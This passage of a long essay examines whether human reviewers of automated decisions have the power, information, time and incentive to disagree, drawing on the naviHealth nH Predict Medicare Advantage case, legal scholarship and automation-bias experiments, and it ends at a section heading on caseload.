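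"Solely" may be the word most worth changing, because it gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids the word. It lets a consumer ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of her data. She can then demand an explanation, give her point of view and request a review of the decision. A lender cannot avoid these duties by having a clerk confirm the refusal, although it could still ask the same clerk to do the review.

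## Reviewers without the power, information or incentive to disagree

A clerk who simply confirms a bank's refusals does not help an applicant whose record still lists a debt she has repaid, and telling him to read the files more carefully might not change that. To overturn the refusal, he would need the authority to approve the loan, a source of facts other than the software, some understanding of what the score means, and enough time before the refusal goes out. He would also need to be able to disagree without being penalized at work. If he lacks any one of these, he may be a reviewer in name only.

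### What the clerk would need

A reviewer's authority is easier to check than their information or incentives, because organisations usually write it down, but the written rules can mislead. A bank may let its loan officers override the software "in exceptional cases" but send every such case to a credit committee that rejects nearly all of them, so the officers can only recommend loans.

An officer with full authority still needs facts that the software did not use, such as the applicant's receipt. Without them, he can check only whether the software applied its rules correctly. Uber's risk team had the same difficulty with drivers it had never spoken to.

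The reviewer also has to understand the output. A score of 38 might mean that the applicant has a 38% chance of repaying, or that 38% of applicants scored lower. A reviewer who doesn't know which meaning is correct, or which data the software leaves out, cannot recognise the cases it handles badly. The professors in the Portuguese exam monitoring case would have had this problem.

The review must also take place after the software produces its output and before the refusal. Reviewing the decision after the refusal may be too late to help, and setting the cut-off in advance is too early, as the Italian authority held about Foodinho's parameters.

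Finally, the officer must be able to disagree without being penalized. A bank can openly punish disagreement by marking down staff who often overrule the software, but ordinary record-keeping can have the same effect. If he lends to her against the score and she defaults, the loss appears under his name, but if he refuses her and she would have repaid, nobody finds out. An officer who wants a clean record will therefore follow a low score even when he doubts it.

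### One click to agree

The design of the screen can also discourage disagreement. Suppose an officer can confirm a refusal with one click, in five seconds, but needs twenty minutes to change it because he must write a reason and get a supervisor's approval. If he thinks six of the day's refusals are wrong, changing them all would take two hours, so he will probably change only the ones he feels sure about.

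An objection often starts weak and becomes strong when somebody looks into it, so discouraging only the weaker objections, as this does, can matter more than a bank might expect. The repaid debt is at first only an old entry that seems odd beside an otherwise good record. The officer would have to phone the applicant to learn more, and the one-click alternative makes that call less likely.

A bank has good reason to ask for an explanation when an officer disagrees with the software, because the officer may be doing a friend a favour or acting on a prejudice. But if the bank asks only then, it learns nothing about why its officers agree with the software.

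### Staying within 1% of nH Predict

A health insurance case in the US shows how these conditions can fail together. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Many members go from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury, and the insurer decides how long to pay. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay.

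A company called naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and for several competitors. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long she will need to stay.

As described in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's procedure favours the patient. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve further care but not deny it, so a coordinator who disagrees with the predicted date can extend the stay alone. Any denial must come from one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The company says they apply Medicare's criteria to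 each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Former employees gave a very different account to Ross and Herman (2023), whose investigation for the health news site STAT also drew on internal documents. In 2022 naviHealth set its coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former staff said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing it, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

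The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay 101 days between them. One case manager had 27 patients, and the software predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it had predicted the same for all 27, the total would be 459 days and the margin about four and a half days. One patient with a bad infection could use up that margin, and any further extension would then have to be offset by a shorter stay for another patient.

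The 2023 target also counted short stays, which include those of patients who soon go back to hospital. A patient who got worse and went back early would therefore presumably have improved the case manager's average.

UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to deny care or reward employees for doing so. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several measures, that the company did not apply it to individual patients, and that missing it only led supervisors to look at the reasons. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her partly for missing the target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal does not show whether the company would have fired her for missing the target alone.

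In 2021 staff complained internally that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although the coordinators had clearly noted that these patients were not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, the doctor with the authority to continue payment was not using the facts recorded by the coordinators, who could not enforce their own recommendations. The company said that it trains its doctors to read all the documents and that it was unaware of these complaints.

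Even by UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict has some influence, because coordinators use it to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still needs care. They may choose other dates, but a patient reviewed on day 16 can lose her coverage that day, so the prediction helps determine when she first risks losing it.

The staff also could not easily judge when a prediction was unreliable. The company has not disclosed exactly which patients are in the database, and it could not point Ross and Herman to a peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. Several former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding a patient's condition but objected to treating its predictions as deadlines.

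### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the 1% target, families of deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at home. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that the company knew this. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

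The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the families rely on a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its promise. The court has not decided whether a physician makes the decision if he signs a denial that the software has in effect already settled, which is the same question European courts face with "solely".

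The families, however, have gained access to evidence that the German claimants against SCHUFA could not get. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw nH Predict, and whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. It does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

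The court cited a 2024 Senate investigation to explain why older records mattered. The investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the predictions contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so it is unclear how much the predictions contributed. The records on staff incentives may show more.

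In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer over a year after the deadline, despite the plaintiffs' opposition. The amendment concerned a defence based on the rates the company files with regulators. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other patients. The last filing on Georgetown Law's list is a scheduling order of 18 September 2026. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions.

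### Asking for a second look

A person who gets no real review before a decision may not get one afterwards either, because the second reviewer can also lack the power, information or incentive to disagree. Sending in her receipt doesn't help the loan applicant if the procedure lets the officer check only whether the software ran properly.

Medicare Advantage has a five-stage appeal process, and the first appeal goes to the insurer that issued the denial. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and whose doctor told her to keep off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict projected a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after that. Her appeals to the insurer and to an outside review organisation both failed. In November a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay for her treatment in full. By then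 she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in the summer of 2022. A few days after the second, naviHealth issued a third denial, and he lost that appeal. His first two reviewers could evidently overturn a denial but could not stop the company from issuing another.

Appeals could also count against staff. Former case managers said that when a patient appealed, their supervisors asked what had gone wrong and why the patient had not been ready to leave on the predicted date. This gave case managers a reason to want fewer appeals.

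Federal records show that when patients contest denials of skilled nursing care, their own insurer or an outside reviewer eventually overturns most of them. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals don't show that most uncontested denials were wrong too. But they do suggest that reviewers with the power to reject denials will reject many of them.

### What the organisation gets from a nominal reviewer

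Why would an organisation that wants the savings from automation pay people to approve the results, when it could simply automate? naviHealth's savings were large. A 2022 paper by executives of Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought it, reported that naviHealth cut costs by more than 20% per episode of care, and Ross and Herman estimate that this saves UnitedHealth several hundred million dollars a year. Some of that money would have paid for unnecessary care, since nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients as long as possible.

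Having reviewers lets the company answer its critics. When asked about nH Predict, UnitedHealth replies that medical directors make the adverse decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much thought the directors gave each decision they signed.

Sociologists described this kind of arrangement long before AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because others expect them, and then "decouple" these structures from daily work. An office can have a review procedure that satisfies visitors while its staff work to a production target. This can happen without anyone lying, because the compliance department writes the procedure, the operations department sets the target, and they may never compare the two.

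Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Many employers therefore set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures as visible signs of compliance. In later work, Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. The Amsterdam district court similarly relied on Uber's two-employee rule in 2021.

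A nominal reviewer can also take the blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the responsibility, even if that human had little control, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Lynch's job fits this description. Families screamed at her when payments ended, and she told them that she was only the messenger and a physician had the final say. The idea fits the physicians less well, because a doctor who has the authority to read a file and reject a denial, and does neither, deserves at least some of the blame.

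Ben Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that these policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Such policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green finds no good evidence that they can. A welfare office might be refused permission to run an unreliable fraud detector without human review, but get permission if it promises that an official will check every result. If the official cannot catch the errors, people are worse off than if the law had not offered that option and the office had dropped the software.

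The argument depends on what would have happened without the promise of review. If the office would have used the detector anyway, even a weak reviewer may catch a few mistakes, and the promise has done people little harm. Green's objection is strongest when the detector is approved only because review was promised. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) mention a rule that could have worked this way. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave developers a reason to say their systems had a "human in the loop" without being more specific. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

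### The price of a promise nobody can check

A legislator might respond to Green by requiring that the reviewer be able to disagree. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act does roughly this for high-risk uses such as assessing creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or override its output, although the EU has postponed the obligations for these uses until December 2027.

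*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains why this is hard to enforce. A refusal looks the same whether or not the officer could have reversed it. A regulator can see that the bank appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence of what that person can do. An officer's ability to override also decays when the software is good, presumably because a reviewer who seldom sees an error gets little practice in finding one.

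Bauer therefore looks at a financial guarantee. In the model, a firm uses AI to do expert work, such as auditing accounts or reading scans, and sells it to a client who cannot tell whether a capable human reviewed it. The firm promises to pay an amount *L* if the work fails and the client can prove it. A firm with capable reviewers rarely has to pay, so it can afford a promise that would be too expensive for a firm without them.

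If a firm promises to pay a client *L* when its work fails, and she can prove a failure with probability θ, she receives θ*L* on average when it fails. To compensate her fully, the firm must set *L* to at least *v*/θ, where *v* is the value of the work. Bauer sets θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ is how far the checker relies on the same AI model as the producer, and κ is the share of AI errors they then have in common. If θ₀ is 0.85 and ξκ is 0.4, θ is 0.51, and the firm has to promise almost twice the value of the work.

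Such a promise is credible only if the firm has the money and a court will enforce it. In Bauer's account, American courts limit agreed damages to the anticipated or actual loss, so the guarantee works only if clients can prove every failure. English courts may enforce more if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would accept human backup as such an interest only if the promise distinguishes capable firms when damages are set at the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce. The court would then enforce damages of up to four times the loss, and otherwise only the loss.

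The multiple of the loss that firms expect courts to enforce, *m*, then depends on its own current value. In the next period it moves towards 1 + 3*F*(*m*), where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of *m* times the loss is large enough. If firms expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the promise is large enough in 46% of Bauer's cases, so *m* moves towards 2.38 and, over later periods, towards 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, the promise is large enough in only about 1% of cases, and *m* falls to 1. The threshold between these outcomes is 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough and firms can no longer pay that much, expectations can fall below the threshold and stay there after the insurers return.

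The figures deserve little weight. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, based them on legal sources and assumptions rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model also concerns penalty clauses in contracts, not regulators' fines, and the parties could avoid much of the problem by drafting the payment as something other than a penalty.

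The reason for setting the payment above the loss seems to apply more widely. If a regulator catches one sham review in ten, the fine has to exceed ten times what the organisation saved, or sham reviews will still be profitable on average. In Millam's case the judge ordered the insurer to pay for her treatment in full, which it should have done in the first place. An insurer has little financial reason to give its reviewers more freedom if wrongful denials cost it no more than this and many patients never appeal.

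### Reviewers who resist, and the value of consistency

Reviewers in such organisations do not always give in. The naviHealth coordinators wrote complaints, asked for extensions, and in some cases raised the same patient twice. Those who later spoke to journalists are probably more critical than the colleagues who stayed, so we cannot tell how common this was. But these coordinators were not rubber-stamping, because they had considered the prediction and decided it was wrong. Most of their requests still failed, according to Lynch and two other former case managers.

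A company can also have good reasons for keeping its reviewers close to a prediction. Two patients with the same injury and the same help at home should not get 14 and 30 days of care because they have different case managers. Patients usually want to go home, where their risk of infection is also lower, and one former coordinator supported nH Predict for this reason. A bank officer who overrides the software whenever an applicant reminds him of himself makes the decisions less fair.

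Consistency is valuable when cases are alike, but a prediction based on averages treats some patients as alike when they are not. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of past stays also depended on whether patients could afford to remain and had family to look after them. Applying such a prediction uniformly carries those differences over to new patients.

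An insurer can seek consistency by asking case managers to explain long extensions and comparing how they treat similar patients. But a limit on total extra days applies however good the explanations are. A case manager with a margin of four and a half days for 27 patients could have had a sound medical reason for every extension and still have missed the target.

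## Automation bias: why reviewers who may disagree seldom do

A loan officer who has the power, information, time and freedom to disagree with the software may still confirm its refusal of a loan when the applicant's file contradicts that decision. Psychologists attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it.

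*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer does this if the record contains a stranger's debt and he overlooks the mix-up because the software raised no warning. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as the officer does if he refuses the woman because the software recommends it, even though the receipt for her repaid debt is in the file.

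### Students in a flight simulator

The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all.

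Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other points, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided these errors without any expertise, because the correct information was on the same screen.

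Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but it also caused errors that people working alone hardly ever made. A bank that introduces scoring may likewise make fewer mistakes in total, while the remaining ones fall on applicants whose cases the software handles badly and who most need the officer to check.

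### Why people follow a system

The simplest explanation is that agreeing takes less effort than checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for annotating data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

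People also learn to trust a system that has been right so far. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described examining the system's work at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this." In a mammography experiment summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately established a record of accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

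People do not seem to need a high opinion of a system to follow it, though. The students in the flight simulator thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed it when their own gauges contradicted it. Those who thought it failed more often did tend to make fewer errors.

Anchoring is a third possible cause. Someone who sees a figure before forming a view may start from it and adjust too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more readily if they saw it before making their own. But the crowdsourcing experiment in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found that participants did not anchor on an algorithm's predictions of rearrest.

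Finally, a person may feel that checking is partly the machine's job. In the flight simulator, students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the students alone, which is another reason to doubt Uber's two-employee rule.

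Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulated cockpit. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

The same pilots tended to "remember" cues that would have confirmed what the automation indicated, although those cues had never appeared. A loan officer could similarly tell a court, sincerely, that he had checked the payment history when he had only assumed that it supported the score.

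### Better diagnoses with new mistakes

Many of the experiments come from medicine, partly because researchers often know the correct diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians examine MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician did this both with and without AI assistance. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, but 45.5% of the mistakes they made with AI were associated with automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

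The second figure concerns only a few knees. An average clinician misdiagnosed about 26 of the 200 knees without the AI and about seven with it, and automation bias accounted for roughly three of those seven. Withdrawing the AI because of those three would add about 18 wrong diagnoses. But the better average would be little comfort to a patient among the three, especially if the clinician would have diagnosed the knee correctly without the AI.

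A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar asymmetry. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much as the whole group from correct feedback but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). They could recognise, or at least accept, good advice about as well as anyone, but had less knowledge to help them resist bad advice.

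### Advice from language models

A language model gives its user an argument as well as an answer. The argument might make errors easier to find, because a reviewer can check each step, or harder, because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look well founded. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

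The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's original recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups looked at the advice.

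Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians given flawed advice also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If these averages cover all six patients, as they seem to, the effect was presumably about twice as large for the three patients about whom the advice was flawed.

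The trial is fairly strong evidence that neither general training nor the freedom to ignore a system prevents people from following its errors. The age of the model hardly matters, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. But the trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians with a partly wrong assistant did worse than they would have alone. The physicians also had reason to expect good advice, since ChatGPT's real recommendations were evidently quite accurate.

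### Overseeing an agent

Reviewing becomes harder when an AI agent carries out a task of many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and hands over the result. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the test but violated a stated requirement. Participants knew from the instructions that the test covered only basic functions, so passing it was not enough.

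They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right. A bank could therefore learn very little by asking its officers how confident they are in their decisions.

Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Part of that difference must be the time spent on the repair. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

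A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample was small, with 18 people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the finding holds up, a loan officer who has just caught a mistake will look closely at the next application, then relax again after a few sound ones.

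Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use, because people who rely on automation lose the skills and awareness they need to oversee it. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and the evidence on AI agents in particular is still early. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with a much simpler task, in which the effect of the advice lasted after it was removed. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations for one type of sample. People who received this advice misclassified about a third of those samples, compared with 4% among people who worked alone. In a second phase without the advice, those who had received it with no warning about errors still misclassified 24%, compared with 6% among people who had never had it.

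If something similar happens at work, an officer who has used a scoring system for years may have learned to make the same mistakes. Asking him to judge an application without the score would not fully restore his independence.

### People who distrust the software

Research on algorithm aversion seems to show the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats aversion and automation bias as competing tendencies, and suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to dominate.

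*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often people accept incorrect advice with how often they reject correct advice, in one group at the US military academy at West Point and another from the general public. Participants made an identification using a guide, received advice, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to a wrong recommendation, was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

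The order of the steps probably influenced this result. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, while a loan officer usually opens a file with the score at the top. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it did not capture problems that people overlook because the system missed them.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) also found plenty of disagreement, but it did not make predictions more accurate than the algorithm's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted how risky criminal defendants were after seeing an algorithm's risk score. Their predictions were less accurate than the score, and they could not judge how accurate either one was. Their disagreements were also racially biased. For Black defendants, they were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the algorithm did,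 and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one.

A score can also change a decision without anybody adopting it as a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 laypeople make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. In the loan decisions, people who saw a risk assessment became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These decisions require weighing the risk of default against the applicant's need for the improvements, but the software estimated only the risk. An official who disagrees with many individual scores may still give risk more weight because of the scoring system.

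### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

The best-known contrary findings on public decisions come from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm's prediction had no more influence than the expert's, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in particular. A second experiment with 904 people confirmed this.

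The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people use advice when it agrees with what they already believe.

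They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. They found no selective adherence either, so the evidence for it comes only from the earlier participants, who were not officials. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to this mistake than they would have been a few years earlier.

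These experiments show that people give algorithms no more weight than human experts, at least for predictions about teachers, but they do not show that people check either one. An official who copies an expert's prediction as readily as an algorithm's has no special bias towards machines, but in both cases the teacher gets no independent judgement. For the right to a human decision, whether the reviewer considers the case matters much more than whether he would have trusted a colleague just as blindly.

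Selective adherence could also be hard to notice. Suppose a loan officer questions the software's refusals when applicants remind him of his neighbours, but confirms them when applicants have foreign names. He overrides the software fairly often, so he appears to review its decisions independently. But applicants with foreign names get no independent review, because his prejudice makes their refusals seem plausible to him.

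### When deferring is reasonable

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with a system may simply have noticed that it is better than he is. Suppose that the bank's software errs in 5% of applications and the officer, judging alone, in 15%. Each answers only yes or no, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The software is right and the officer wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the officer is right and the software wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. So they disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the software is right in 0.1425/0.185, or about 77%, of those. For 2,000 applications, the numbers are:

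| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 1,615 | 85 |
| Officer wrong | 285 | 15 |

The bank makes 300 mistakes if the officer always insists on his own view and 100 if he always defers. An officer who knows these figures and nothing else about a disagreement should follow the software, and it would be wrong to call his deference a bias.

If a reviewer settled all 370 disagreements correctly, the only remaining errors would be the 15 cases in which both were wrong. To do that, he would have to tell the 85 disagreements in which he is right from the 285 in which he is wrong. Always deferring gets 285 of the 370 right, so reviewing every disagreement improves on it only if he chooses correctly more than 77% of the time. The workers in Green and Chen's experiment evidently could not do this.

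Assuming independent errors rather overstates the officer's ability to catch the software's mistakes. If he reads the same faulty credit record as the software, they will often be wrong together. If both are wrong in 80 of the 2,000 cases instead of 15, with the same overall error rates, they disagree in only 240 cases, and the software is right in 220 of them, or 92%. Deferring becomes even more sensible, but a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would now prevent only 20 of the software's 100 mistakes. Deferring makes sense and the review is weak for the same reason, which is that the officer has no information that the software lacks.

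The 77% figure is an average over all disagreements, most of which involve no document like the woman's receipt for her repaid debt. Once the officer has good evidence that the record is wrong and sees that the debt was the reason for the refusal, the software is much less likely to be right about her. If he still confirms the refusal because the software is usually right, he is using an average to dismiss evidence about her case, which is automation bias.

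This distinction matters because many of the experiments count every acceptance of wrong advice as bias. A radiologist who has seen ten correct suggestions in a row and is unsure about the eleventh image may reasonably lean towards the suggestion. The flight simulator experiment gives clearer evidence of bias, because the students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. However reliable they thought the aid was, they had no good reason to follow it against a gauge they had read, though a busy student might reasonably have decided not to check every gauge.

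Reasonable deference still leaves the applicant without a human decision. If the officer always accepts the software's answer, nothing in the applicant's file can change the result, however accurate the software is on average. She benefits from the lower error rate but has nobody to persuade. If he instead reads her explanation and decides that it does not outweigh the score, he has agreed with the software after making up his own mind, and a stronger explanation could have changed his answer.

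### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments can establish that advice caused a mistake, because researchers randomly assign the advice people see and know the right answer. In a bank, by contrast, if an officer and the software agree to refuse a loan, an observer can't tell what the officer would have decided alone, and nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

We can't tell from these experiments whether real clinicians follow bad advice more or less often than the participants did. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases in the mammography experiment and in half of the cases in the trial with physicians, far more than any hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, while a reviewer in a real office may see hundreds of correct outputs between two mistakes and stop looking for errors.

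Many participants also take the task less seriously than an official would. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, people assessed most cases in less than ten seconds. Judges' real decisions, unlike the participants' predictions, depended partly on things other than the likelihood of rearrest. A judge may therefore have a legitimate reason to depart from a risk score, even if an experiment on prediction would count the departure as an error. Officials also have supervisors, targets and careers, which can make them more careful or more compliant, as the case managers at naviHealth found.

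Studies of real decisions are rarer than laboratory studies, and more favourable to human reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each report about a child and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, which let the researchers compare how staff handled correct and incorrect ones. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In particular, they tended to avoid errors of omission when the score was too low. Besides seeing the score, they had heard what the caller reported.

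*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scored each arrested person's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge received this information only in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, with or without its help. The reason for deferring in the loan example did not hold in that courtroom, because the software was not more accurate than the judge.

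## Caseload: what happens to review when time runs short

Even a reviewer who is better than the software may add nothing if he has no time to look at the case. Suppose a bank asks one loan officer to confirm 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. If a real check takes 12 minutes, because he has to compare the credit record with the applicant's documents and sometimes phone her, he can check only 40 applications. He confirms the software's answer on the other 360 without reading them.

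He could instead give every applicant 72 seconds. He would then notice an income with a missing zero, but he would have no time to ask the woman about the debt on her record and learn that she has repaid it. If 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong and he picks 40 applications at random for a full check, he will find two of the 20 on average, and more training or courage would not help him find the other 18.

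### 300,000 denials in two months

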